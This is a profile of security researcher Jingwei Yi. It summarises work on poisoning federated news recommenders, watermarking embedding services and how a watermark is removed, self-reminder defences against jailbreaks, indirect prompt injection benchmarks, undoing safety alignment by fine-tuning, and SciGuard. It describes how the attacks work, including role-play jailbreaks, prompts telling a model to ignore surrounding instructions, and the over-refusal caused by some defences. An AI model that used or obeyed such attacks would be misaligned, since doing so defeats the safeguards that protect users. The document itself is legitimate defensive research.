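# Jingwei Yi: career and research in the security of recommender systems and language models

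## Education, collaborators and career

Jingwei Yi is a computer scientist who studies how people attack, misuse or copy machine-learning systems, and how developers can stop them. Yi earned a doctorate at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, jointly with Microsoft Research Asia, and then joined the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. Most of Yi's work concerns either news recommenders, which choose the articles a reader sees, or large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4, which learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests.

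Yi is best known for two papers on LLMs. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed wrapping each user's request in a reminder to behave responsibly, which makes it harder to get ChatGPT to break its rules. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, which it presents as the first benchmark for attacks in which a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Other researchers have since used BIPIA, including Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who tested a detector of hidden instructions on it in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*.

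### Education and posts

On a personal homepage archived in January 2026, Yi lists a bachelor's degree in information security from USTC, followed by the joint doctorate. Xing Xie supervised the doctorate at Microsoft Research Asia, and Guangzhong Sun supervised it at USTC. Yi gives no years for either degree and does not name a thesis.

*Efficient-FedRec* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a more efficient way to train news recommenders on users' own devices, lists a USTC address for Yi in September 2021. *ImageRef-VL* (Yi, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper about chatbots that illustrate their answers, still lists one in January 2025. Since Yi describes the doctorate on the homepage as "recently obtained", 2025 is the most likely year for it. This inference is not very secure, because Yi did the ImageRef-VL work as an intern at the technology company ByteDance, and an address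 on a paper can lag behind an author's actual position.

According to Yi's homepage, Yi is currently a researcher at BAAI's Large Language Model Security Center, focusing on the societal, safety and security problems of LLMs. The newest of the homepage's selected papers is ImageRef-VL, which appeared before the earliest evidence of the BAAI post. No thesis title, 2026 paper or later change of job was found.

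### From news recommendation to language models

Yi's earliest papers are about news recommendation, and some of their methods reappear in the later work. In a news recommender, a news model converts each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. *UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a headline about the best PlayStation 5 games, which should lie near one about a new Marvel game and far from one about the war in Ukraine. A user model converts the articles a reader has clicked on into a list of the same length. To predict whether the reader will click on a new article, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, with a high total meaning that a click is likely.

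Clicks reveal a good deal about a person, and privacy law limits what companies may do with them. One response is federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's clicks. The server sends the current model to a random group of devices. Each device trains its copy on the clicks stored there and sends back only the resulting changes. The server averages these into the shared model and starts another round. Devices with more data usually get more weight, so one that reports 200 examples counts twice as much as one that reports 100.

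Efficient-FedRec addresses the load this arrangement puts on users' devices. In one existing recommender, the news model held 110 million of the 110.7 million parameters (the numbers set by training), which is a lot for a phone to handle. Yi and colleagues therefore kept the news model on the server and sent each device only the small user model and the embeddings it needed.

In this arrangement, the server cannot inspect the data behind an update. UA-FedRec exploits this weakness with a poisoning attack, in which the attacker corrupts the shared model by sending harmful updates from devices they control. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense against devices that exaggerate how much data they hold.

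Companies also sell embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces from a customer's text. A rival who buys enough of them can train a copy of the model. In *Are You Copying My Model?*, Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) designed EmbMarker, a hidden watermark that carries over into such a copy.

By 2023 Yi was also working on chat models. Before releasing a chat model, developers usually align it, which means training it to behave in line with human values, including by refusing harmful requests. Much of this training is fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Users can often get round alignment with a jailbreak, a prompt that leads the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Self-reminders are a defence against jailbreaks. *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) proposed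 SciGuard, a system that sits between users and chemistry models and screens out dangerous requests. Neither defence helps much against an attacker who can download the model's files, because the attacker can then fine-tune it again. Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024) reversed alignment this way in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*.

Much of this research measures danger by the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 30 attempts in 100 succeed, the ASR is 30%, and lower is safer. ASRs from different papers are hard to compare because researchers choose how to judge success and which attacks to count. To check thousands of answers for BIPIA, Yi and colleagues combined fixed rules with an LLM acting as judge. Xie and colleagues started from a public collection of 76 jailbreak prompts and kept 58, dropping those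 that worked on undefended ChatGPT no more than 20% of the time. This is sensible for testing a defence, but it raises the ASR for the undefended model.

### Work outside security, and prizes

Efficient-FedRec is one of several early papers on reducing the computation language models need so that everyday services can use them. In another, *Tiny-NewsRec*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2021) first adapted a general language model to news by training it to match headlines with their articles. They then trained a smaller model in two stages to imitate it, so that the recommender would run faster without losing much accuracy.

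In *Effective and Efficient Query-aware Snippet Extraction for Web Search* (2022), Yi, Wu and colleagues proposed a method for choosing the few sentences that a search engine shows under each result. The method processes the query together with every sentence on the page, which is thorough but slow. A faster version selects candidate sentences using embeddings computed in advance, then applies the slower method only to those.

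FedLoke is a method for federated learning when only some of the data is labeled and the kind of data varies from device to device. It comes from a 2023 paper by Chao Zhang and colleagues, with Yi as third author.

ImageRef-VL is a later paper that has little to do with Yi's other work. Chatbots that answer from retrieved web pages can cite the text but are poor at using the pictures, even when a picture, of a Brachiosaurus for example, would explain more than a paragraph. Yi and colleagues used existing models to draft illustrated answers, selected the good ones by hand and fine-tuned open models on them. They report an 88% improvement over the best open models on a test set of 456 examples that they built.

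Yi also lists three competition prizes on the homepage. The closest to the later research is a third prize in the large-model track of a red-teaming contest at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Yi entered a faster version of GCG, a method that searches automatically for strings of text that make an aligned model comply. Yi was also first runner-up in a 2022 contest at the data-management conference CIKM, on federated learning across devices with different tasks to learn. The remaining award is a first prize in China's national information security contest for college students, for a way of watermarking digital documents through their fonts. Yi gives no year for this prize, but if it dates from the bachelor's degree, as the name of the contest suggests, Yi was working on watermarks well before EmbMarker.

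### Co-authors

Yi's homepage lists twelve papers, all co-written, often with the same few people. Fangzhao Wu of Microsoft Research Asia worked on ten of them. Wu is corresponding author of the self-reminder and BIPIA papers and shares that role on EmbMarker with Tong Xu of USTC. A corresponding author answers questions about a paper and is often the senior person behind the project. Wu also led the work on MIND, a public dataset of clicks from Microsoft News that Efficient-FedRec and EmbMarker both used for testing. Wu worked on both the news papers and the LLM papers, so the change of subject around 2023 looks like the group's decision at least as much as Yi's own.

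Of Yi's two supervisors, Xing Xie is on ten of the papers and Guangzhong Sun on seven. What they did on each is mostly undocumented, though the self-reminder paper's statement of contributions credits Xing Xie and Qifeng Chen with coordinating that project. Bin Zhu, also of Microsoft in Beijing, is on five papers. All five concern attacks or defences rather than efficiency, so Zhu presumably worked on security. The self-reminder paper also acknowledges Zhu's feedback.

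Lingjuan Lyu of Sony AI co-wrote EmbMarker and contributed to the writing of the self-reminder paper as a co-author. Yueqi Xie of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (not to be confused with Xing Xie) shares first authorship with Yi on the self-reminder and BIPIA papers. Yueqi Xie, Lyu and Wu have continued to work on the subject without Yi, and co-wrote a paper with Wen and others on a hidden-instruction detector, which they tested on BIPIA.

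### Credit, venues and dates

In computer science, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. Joint first authors share that credit regardless of name order, and papers mark them with a symbol and a note about equal contribution. Yi is a joint first author on the self-reminders and EmbMarker papers, but citations tend to obscure this by shortening the author lists to "Xie et al." and "Peng et al."

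Yi is sole first author of five of the twelve papers and joint first author of five more, including every paper on protecting LLMs or preventing their misuse. Self-reminders and BIPIA are therefore not Yi's inventions alone. Yueqi Xie and Wu are credited with conceiving the idea of self-reminders, and Yi and Jiawei Shao with implementing it and running the experiments. The public releases of the code and data are in Yi's name alone.

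A similar statement in the SciGuard paper credits Yi with helping to conceive the project, build the benchmarks, run the experiments and write the draft. It does not list Yi among the software's developers. In both statements, Yi's documented contribution is strongest in the experiments.

The table lists the papers in order of their first known version. EMNLP and ACL are language processing conferences, and KDD is a data mining conference.

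| Paper | Preprint | Published | Yi's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient-FedRec | September 2021 | EMNLP 2021 | 1st of 6 |
| Tiny-NewsRec | December 2021 | EMNLP 2022 | 4th of 5 |
| UA-FedRec | February 2022 | KDD 2023 | 1st of 7 |
| Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation | May 2022 | Preprint only | 1st of 6 |
| Query-aware snippet extraction | October 2022 | EMNLP 2022 | 1st of 7 |
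| EmbMarker | May 2023 | ACL 2023 (Area Chair Award) | 2nd of 10, joint first |
| Self-reminders | – | *Nature Machine Intelligence*, December 2023 | 2nd of 8, joint first |
| FedLoke | – | CIKM 2023 | 3rd of 10 |
| SciGuard | December 2023 | *AI for Science*, 2025 | 5th of 14, one of five joint first |
| BIPIA | December 2023 | KDD 2025 | 1st of 7, joint first |
| Vulnerability of safety alignment | – | Findings of ACL 2024 | 1st of 9, joint first |
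| ImageRef-VL | January 2025 | Preprint only | 1st of 7 |

Some of these entries differ from Yi's homepage, which dates BIPIA to KDD 2023. The published version refers to the August 2025 conference in Toronto, and Yi's paper at KDD 2023 was UA-FedRec. The homepage also places Tiny-NewsRec at EMNLP 2021, but *A Survey on LLM-based News Recommender Systems* (2025) lists it in the 2022 proceedings, which fits a preprint from December 2021. The homepage lists SciGuard under an earlier title and dates it 2023. The journal version came out much later, and Nanowerk reported on it in September 2025.

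The gap matters most for BIPIA. It was published in 2025, but its main results are for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and open models of the same generation.

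## Attacks on federated news recommendation and a watermark for embedding services

Efficient-FedRec, Yi's first paper on federated news recommendation, reduced the computation and communication required of each device by keeping the news model on the server. In an earlier method, FedRec, every device trained the whole recommender. When Yi and colleagues tested FedRec with BERT-Base, a widely used language model, as the news model, each device had to exchange about 221 million numbers per round and compute for 52 seconds. Efficient-FedRec reduced these figures to 2.18 million numbers and 0.02 seconds.

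A device can help train a news model it does not hold. It compares predictions with the reader's actual clicks and calculates how each number in the user model and the article embeddings should change to reduce the error. The server adds up these corrections, called gradients, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how the news model must change to produce better embeddings. Apart from some random elements of training, the result is the same as if the devices had trained the whole model.

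The accuracy figures support this. Accuracy is usually measured by AUC, the probability that the recommender scores an article the reader clicked above one the reader skipped. Papers often give AUC as a percentage, so guessing would score 50. On the Microsoft News dataset MIND, Efficient-FedRec reached 67.44 and the full version of FedRec 67.45, compared with 67.79 for a model trained in the ordinary way, with everyone's clicks in one place.

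A device that requests the embeddings of particular articles reveals what its owner has been reading. Efficient-FedRec therefore groups 50 devices together, and each downloads the embeddings for every article that any of them needs, about 1,320 on average. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server learn the group's combined list without learning which device needed which articles. The devices use the same protocol to send their gradients and the number of examples they trained on. The protocol takes 0.71 seconds per device, which the figure of 0.02 seconds leaves out, but the total is still far below 52 seconds.

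Secure aggregation protects readers, but it also shields anyone who sends false updates. The server already has no access to the clicks behind an update, and secure aggregation limits it to the sum of the updates.

### UA-FedRec: poisoning the recommender

Yi's next paper on the subject, UA-FedRec, showed how much damage false updates could do. It describes an untargeted attack, which tries to make recommendations worse for everyone rather than promote a particular article. Earlier attacks of this kind usually needed to control a large share of the devices. Yi and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for a service with millions of users, and they limit the attacker to 1% of devices.

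The attacker can read everything on the devices they control, coordinate those devices and see the titles of at least some articles, but cannot see other readers' clicks or the server's rule for combining updates. The server picks 50 devices at random in each round. If the attacker controls 1% of all devices, about 60% of rounds include none of the attacker's devices, so the attack has to do lasting damage in the other 40%.

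UA-FedRec corrupts the news model by distorting how similar it makes the embeddings of different articles. For each article, the attacker finds the one with the nearest embedding and the one with the farthest, then trains the local model to push the nearest away and pull the farthest closer. The PlayStation headline mentioned earlier would move away from the Marvel headline and towards the one about Ukraine. If the resulting update is suspiciously large, the attacker shrinks it to within three standard deviations of the normal size.

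To attack the user model, the attacker first trains normally on the real clicks stored on the controlled devices to estimate what ordinary updates look like. The attacker then shifts each number in the average update by three standard deviations, against the sign of that number. If ordinary devices would raise a parameter by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker reports 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

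The remaining part of the attack overstates how much data each device holds, which increases the weight of its update. In MIND, the mean is 3.14 examples per device and the standard deviation is 3.00. The attacker reports the mean plus three standard deviations, rounded down:

3.14 + 3 × 3.00 = 12.14, so the device reports 12 examples.

That gives the false update almost four times the average weight. It is also hard to spot, because the largest genuine count in MIND is 62.

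Yi and colleagues tested the attack on NRMS, a standard news recommender. They also tried five defences, each of which changes how the server combines updates:

- Norm-bounding shrinks any update above a set size.
- Krum keeps only the one update that lies closest to its neighbours.
- Multi-Krum keeps several such updates and averages them.
- The median defence takes the middle value for each parameter.
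- Trimmed mean drops the extreme values for each parameter and averages the rest.

| Defence | AUC on MIND, no attack | AUC under UA-FedRec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.73 | 55.81 |
| Norm-bounding | 66.92 | 57.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.80 | 60.30 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.64 | Not reported |
| Krum | 56.97 | Not reported |
| Median | 56.05 | Not reported |

Without a defence, the attack removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The strongest rival attack lowered AUC only to 59.52, and reversing the click labels on the controlled devices had almost no effect. UA-FedRec worked nearly as well when the attacker knew only a tenth of the articles, lowering AUC to 56.02. Leaving out the reversed user-model updates made little difference, probably because a user model already performs poorly when the embeddings are corrupted.

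The paper excludes the last three defences because they damaged the recommender even without an attack. This is a good reason to exclude Krum and the median, which reduced accuracy nearly as much as the attack itself. It is less convincing for trimmed mean, which reduced accuracy by about three points. If trimmed mean had kept that accuracy under attack, it would have beaten both defences that the paper did test.

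Multi-Krum's results also differed on Feeds, a second dataset taken from the Microsoft News app, where most of the loss in AUC came from the defence itself. Multi-Krum reduced AUC from 65.05 to 62.51 with no attack, and UA-FedRec reduced it further, to 61.02.

The tests used the older arrangement, in which each device trains the whole recommender. In Efficient-FedRec, an attacker could still send false gradients for the embeddings and overstate the sample size, but the paper does not measure how well this would work. Defending Efficient-FedRec might also be harder, because norm-bounding and Multi-Krum examine individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

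### A defence against overstated sample sizes

The simplest defense against false sample sizes is to ignore all reported sizes, but this wastes information because updates based on more data are usually more accurate. Another option is to cap the sizes, but this also reduces the influence of genuine users with a lot of data. In the paper on quantity-aware aggregation, posted three months after UA-FedRec, Yi and colleagues proposed FedRA, a method that uses the reported sizes to help find the attackers.

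FedRA relies on the fact that chance variation averages out in large samples. Two ordinary devices with a lot of data should therefore send similar updates, whereas two devices with very little data may differ widely. FedRA measures the distance between two updates and multiplies it by

√(q₁ × q₂ / (q₁ + q₂)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the reported sample sizes. If both devices report 2 examples, the multiplier is 1. If both report 200, it is 10, and the same disagreement counts ten times as much. An attacker who exaggerates a sample size thus has to match the other devices more closely to avoid suspicion.

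The server scores each device by adding up these weighted distances to its nearest neighbours, then drops the devices with the highest scores. It averages the remaining updates, weighting them by sample size. Because the number of attackers in a random group varies, FedRA estimates it in each round by looking for the split that best divides the scores into a low cluster and a high one.

Yi and colleagues tested FedRA with 10% of devices under the attacker's control. One test used MIND to train a model that sorts articles into 18 topics. Without a defence, an attack that pushed updates away from the ordinary average and greatly exaggerated sample sizes reduced accuracy to 8.82%. Accuracy was 71.12% with FedRA and 66.50% with the best defence that ignored sample sizes. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the corresponding figures were 10.00%, 64.21% and 52.85%.

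FedRA did less well when most devices held examples of only one class. Under a simple attack that changes the labels on training examples, its accuracy on CIFAR10 was between 44% and 50%, and Multi-Krum reached 49.88%. The authors say this is because an ordinary device with a lot of unusual data can look like an attacker. This matters for news because readers' interests differ. The paper's mathematical guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes all ordinary devices draw their data from the same distribution.

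The paper tests FedRA against three older attacks with exaggerated sample sizes added, but not against UA-FedRec. The task on MIND is classification, not recommendation. FedRA could therefore plausibly counter one part of UA-FedRec, but there is no direct evidence that it would stop the whole attack.

### EmbMarker: a backdoor as proof of copying

Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor in a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word, and then produces an output the attacker has chosen. EmbMarker uses the same technique for defense.

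A company selling embeddings cannot tell an ordinary customer from one collecting them to train a copy of its model. If it later suspects a rival of selling such a copy, it can send texts to the rival's service and examine the embeddings that come back, but it cannot inspect the model. Earlier watermarks either needed access to the model's parameters or worked only for services that return labels or text. Peng and colleagues therefore put the watermark in the embeddings themselves, so that a copy trained on them also carries it.

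The company first chooses 20 trigger words at random from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1% in a large general collection of texts. Very common words would alter too many embeddings, which would make the service worse and the watermark easier to notice. Very rare words might never appear in the thief's texts, in which case the copy would not learn the watermark. The company also chooses a secret target embedding. Whenever a customer's text contains trigger words, the service mixes some of the target into the answer:

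Q = min(k, m) / m

embedding sent = (1 − Q) × original + Q × target, rescaled to length 1

Here k is the number of different trigger words in the text, and m is the number needed for the full watermark, which the authors set to 4. A text with one trigger word therefore gets a quarter of the watermark and keeps three quarters of its original embedding. With four or more trigger words, the customer receives the target embedding.

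Mixing in a quarter of the target embedding changes the original only slightly. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. Even if the original and the target were at right angles, the mixed embedding would have a similarity of about 0.95 to the original. Most texts contain no trigger words, and most of the rest contain only one.

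To test a suspicious service, the company sends it two sets of texts, one of trigger words and the other of ordinary words. If the service runs on a copied model, the embeddings of the trigger texts should lie closer to the target than those of the ordinary texts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of similarities to the target and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets had the same distribution. In the paper, a p-value below 0.005 counts as evidence of copying.

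EmbMarker had little effect on the quality of the embeddings. When Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on them, adding the watermark changed accuracy from 93.76% to 93.55% on SST2, a dataset of positive and negative texts, and from 77.30% to 77.29% on MIND. The p-values for copied models were below 10⁻⁵ on SST2 and MIND, below 10⁻⁶ on Enron Spam (emails) and below 10⁻⁹ on AG News. Without a watermark, the p-values were above 0.34 on SST2 but only above 0.03 on AG News and Enron Spam, so a threshold stricter than the common 0.05, which could have led to false accusations, is sensible.

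The paper also considers a thief who disguises the copy by moving every number in its embeddings along by one place. Customers would notice no difference, because similarities between the copy's own embeddings stay the same, but a comparison with the company's target would fail. The paper therefore uses the embedding of a secret text as the target. The company can then ask the suspicious service to embed that text and use the returned embedding for the comparison. With this change, the p-values stayed below 10⁻⁵ on all four datasets.

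### WARDEN and later watermarks

*WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a thief could find and remove EmbMarker's watermark before training a copy. The attack works because EmbMarker mixes the same target into every marked embedding, so those embeddings share a component unrelated to their meaning.

Their attack sorts the purchased embeddings into clusters. Within each cluster, it compares the similarity of each pair of texts with their similarity under an independent model. Pairs with an unusual discrepancy probably contain the watermark. The attack then extracts the main directions that the suspicious embeddings share and subtracts those directions from the whole collection. In their tests, a combination of these directions matched the secret target with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

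| Dataset | Accuracy with EmbMarker | Accuracy after removal | p-value before | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.12% | 90.46% | < 10⁻³ | > 0.04 |
| MIND | 77.19% | 75.51% | < 10⁻⁶ | > 0.21 |
| AG News | 93.52% | 92.87% | < 10⁻⁹ | > 0.22 |
| Enron Spam | 94.61% | 95.56% | < 10⁻⁶ | > 0.62 |

After the watermark is removed, EmbMarker's test would not flag any of the copies at the 0.005 threshold. Removal lowers accuracy somewhat on three of the datasets, but the copies are still useful.

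Shetty and colleagues proposed WARDEN as a replacement. It divides the trigger words into groups and gives each group its own target embedding, so a thief has to find all of the targets to remove the watermark. The company needs to detect only one target to claim that a model is a copy, which gives an innocent model more chances of being flagged. For example, ten independent tests at a threshold of 0.005 would wrongly flag an innocent model about 5% of the time. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that false positives can occur with many watermarks, and they advise companies to run trials before choosing how many to use.

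WARDEN still depends on trigger words, and a thief may be able to weaken such watermarks by paraphrasing texts. *WET* (2024) avoids triggers by applying a secret mathematical transformation to every embedding. However, *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that shifting or cutting off some of an embedding's numbers can seriously weaken WET. The modified EmbMarker could handle shifting.

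Other researchers have used the meaning of a text as the trigger. *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the space of possible embeddings into regions and marks only the texts that fall in certain secret regions. *RegionMarker* (2025) takes a similar approach, and its marked embeddings kept a similarity above 0.95 to the originals. Paraphrasing should damage these watermarks less, since a reworded text usually keeps its meaning.

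Chen and colleagues warn that region-based watermarks can produce false positives because some natural embeddings happen to lie close to a target. Their method, GeoMark, uses a single target, as EmbMarker does, but marks texts in several small neighbourhoods far from it. They report that GeoMark withstands paraphrasing, changes to the embedding's dimensions and the removal attack from WARDEN. They count any p-value below 0.05 as a successful detection, a threshold ten times looser than EmbMarker's.

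EmbMarker's original watermark is therefore no longer a safe choice, but later work still builds on the paper. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) credits it with the first watermark against this kind of copying. WARDEN, GeoMark and the method of Li and colleagues all use its four datasets and statistical test. *HaloMark* (2026) lists EmbMarker and its successors as the closest earlier work, although HaloMark is meant to trace individual embeddings.

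Even a watermark that nobody could remove would be of limited use. *Let Them Steal* (2026) points out that watermarking does not interfere with copying, and that by the time a company detects the watermark, the thief already has a trained model.

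## Defences against misuse of language models

EmbMarker helps a company catch customers who copy its model. Three of Yi's other papers deal with people who use a model to produce something harmful. The best known proposes the self-reminder, which aims to stop jailbreaks by changing only the text the model receives.

### How self-reminders work

The idea comes from psychology. People can give themselves a cue, such as a note by the door, to help them stick to a plan or control an impulse. Xie and colleagues suspected that a similar cue would work on ChatGPT, because in many jailbreaks the user already does something like this by telling the model that it is in a special mode where the usual rules do not apply. If a user can set a mode this way, the company running the service should be able to as well.

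The company places every request between two reminders. The first is an instruction to ChatGPT to answer the query responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content. The second repeats the main point after the query. Together they add about 40 words. This is a black-box defence, meaning it changes only the prompt and needs no access to the model's parameters, so a business that rents the model over the internet can use it too.

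Using both reminders worked better than using either alone, and the first was more effective on its own than the second. A praising tone worked slightly better than a plain or warning one. Xie and colleagues also had ChatGPT write five reminders, then used GPT-4 to study the failures and improve the wording over as many as ten rounds. All the versions lowered the ASR, so the defence does not depend on one particular wording.

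### Results on 2023 models

The test set combines 58 jailbreak prompts with 10 harmful requests, which gives 580 attacks. Some requests are for misinformation, such as fake news, and others are for openly harmful material, such as scam emails. All but one of the jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who is free of the usual rules. Xie and colleagues ran every attack five times on each model. They used two automatic checks to assess the answers, and people settled the cases where the checks disagreed.

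| Model | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

Misinformation was harder to stop than openly harmful material, perhaps because a request for a news story contains fewer words that reveal its harmful purpose. With the reminder, five of the ten requests never succeeded against GPT-4.

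Vicuna benefited much less than the others. Its developers had fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama model without much emphasis on alignment, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder helps only a model that already has the relevant values. This is plausible, but it rests on a single poorly aligned model. Size does not explain the difference, since the tested versions of Vicuna and Llama-2 both had 13 billion parameters. But Vicuna may also be worse at following instructions in general, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a lack of values.

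### Costs and weaknesses

Xie and colleagues used 12 standard language tests to check whether the reminder made ChatGPT worse at ordinary work. Most scores barely changed. The largest drop was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%, possibly because the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious and more likely to answer "neither". On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score rose from 79.88 to 82.64.

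None of these tests includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they cannot show whether the reminder makes ChatGPT refuse too often. The authors acknowledge that ChatGPT talked more about its responsibility, which users may find tiresome.

The reminder was weakest against attempts to extract people's email addresses. With an ordinary jailbreak, ChatGPT gave out an address at the energy company Enron 62.60% of the time without the reminder and 21.00% with it. The strongest attack, which added an invented reply from ChatGPT accepting the jailbreak, succeeded 93.20% of the time without the reminder and 80.00% with it. Many of the addresses were wrong, but 46.40% of attempts produced the right one even with the reminder.

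An attacker who knows about the reminder can also write a jailbreak to counter it. Xie and colleagues tried two that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions around the user's text, and the defence generally still worked. But they designed both attacks themselves, and the success rate varied with the wording, so an outsider with more time might well find a more effective attack.

### Tests on newer models

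The jailbreaks in the 2023 test set have become much less effective. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested three well-known role-play jailbreaks on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each succeeded for at most 1% of harmful requests, whereas asking directly succeeded for 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. Developers have probably trained newer models to recognise the characters these jailbreaks use. Other attacks still work, and the strongest in the study succeeded for 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude.

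Luo and Han then tested the self-reminder against five stronger attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. It reduced the ASR by only 18.1% on average. Part of the gap from the 2023 results comes from the way they count. They gave the attacker between 5 and 80 tries per request and counted a success if any of them worked, while Xie and colleagues averaged over single tries. Suppose that each try against ChatGPT with the reminder succeeds 19.34% of the time and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is then

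1 − (1 − 0.1934)⁵ ≈ 0.66.

Without the reminder, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds would be over 99%. The reminder cuts the success rate of a single try by 71%, but would therefore cut the chance of success in five tries by only about a third. The five-try figure is more useful to a company worried about persistent attackers.

The self-reminder still outperformed the three other prompt changes that Luo and Han tested at this stage, but separate models that screen requests did much better. One from OpenAI reduced the attack success rate by 70.1%. It and the self-reminder each lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 6.7%.

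For systems where security matters most, Luo and Han recommend combining the self-reminder with screening of both requests and answers. This combination reduced the attack success rate by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A combination without the reminder reduced it by 92.3% and 96.1%, but it also used one fewer screening model, so it is unclear how much the reminder contributed. Luo and Han did not test the reminder alone on these two models.

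The side effects can be worse than the 2023 paper suggested. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested the reminder on five small open models from 2024, using harmful requests without jailbreaks. With the reminder, Llama 3.1 answered 3.00% of the requests, down from 7.50%. Mistral's rate hardly changed, and the other three models answered slightly more. Llama 3.1 answered the smallest share even without the reminder, which fits the view that reminders work best on well-aligned models. But the reminder also reduced its accuracy on school maths problems from 81% to 48%, and raised the share of innocent but dangerous-sounding requests it fully refused from 4.8% to 11.7%.

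Meta had a similar experience with Llama 2. It originally supplied the model with a system prompt that stressed safety, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation. In an experiment in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), this prompt lowered the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 92% to 51%, as judged by GPT-4. Meta nevertheless withdrew it because the model refused too many harmless questions.

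Results for safety prompts on more recent models are mixed:

- *SafeRedirect* (2026) describes a system prompt against failures in which a model produces unsafe material in order to finish a task. GPT-5.2 produced none with this prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still did so 17.0% of the time and MiniMax M2.7 26.7%.
- *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) covers 13 models that use outside tools. A safety prompt brought no consistent benefit, although it helped against openly malicious actions such as stealing passwords.
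- In a small set of browser tests in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 resisted every attack whatever the safety wording of the system prompt.

A reminder adds little protection to a model that already refuses nearly everything it should. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with no added defence, and found that small open models gained more from extra protection. Luo and Han's results for GPT-4o show that harder attacks were available. Newer models can also fail under sustained automated attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from Claude Fable 5.

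The self-reminder therefore has a fairly narrow role. It has little effect on poorly aligned models, and the best-aligned models already resist the jailbreaks it was good at stopping. For models in between, it is an extra layer of defence that is easy to add, provided the company first checks how it affects accuracy and refusals.

### SciGuard: an agent in front of chemistry models

Many chemistry models take a molecule as input and return a prediction. They cannot process a written reminder to be responsible, and they have no information about who is asking or why. Yi and colleagues therefore designed SciGuard as an agent, an LLM that can plan steps and use other software. Users send their requests to SciGuard and have no direct access to the chemistry models behind it.

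SciGuard reads each request alongside rules and examples in its prompt. It looks up the substance in chemical databases and searches a collection of laws for relevant passages. If it needs more information, it can run one of the chemistry models, for instance to predict whether a substance is toxic. It then answers, asks the user to confirm something, or refuses. It also keeps a record of earlier requests, which can expose a harmful plan that someone has split into harmless-looking questions.

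The lookups matter because some dangerous substances also have industrial uses, so a simple list of banned words would block legitimate work. Users can also refer to a substance by a technical code instead of its common name.

To test SciGuard, He and colleagues built a benchmark called SciMT, which has four main parts:

- Redteam contains 432 dangerous requests.
- Jailbreak combines 20 jailbreak prompts with 3 risky instructions, and takes its prompts from the same website as the self-reminder test set.
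- ScienceInfo asks about chemical hazards and safe handling.
- Legislation has 70 multiple-choice questions about laws on matters such as exports, pollution and health.

An LLM scores the answers to the first two parts for harmlessness, with 5 as the best score. Its scores agreed closely with human ratings of a sample. The other two parts are scored by the percentage of correct answers. Another 115 harmless questions test whether a system refuses too often.

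| System | Redteam | Jailbreak | ScienceInfo | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.89 | 4.33 | 87.50% | 68.57% |
| SciGuard with GPT-4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 90.00% | 84.29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.98 | 3.60 | 75.00% | 64.29% |
| SciGuard with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.00 | 4.88 | 88.75% | 87.14% |
| Mixtral | 4.63 | 2.85 | 63.75% | 40.00% |
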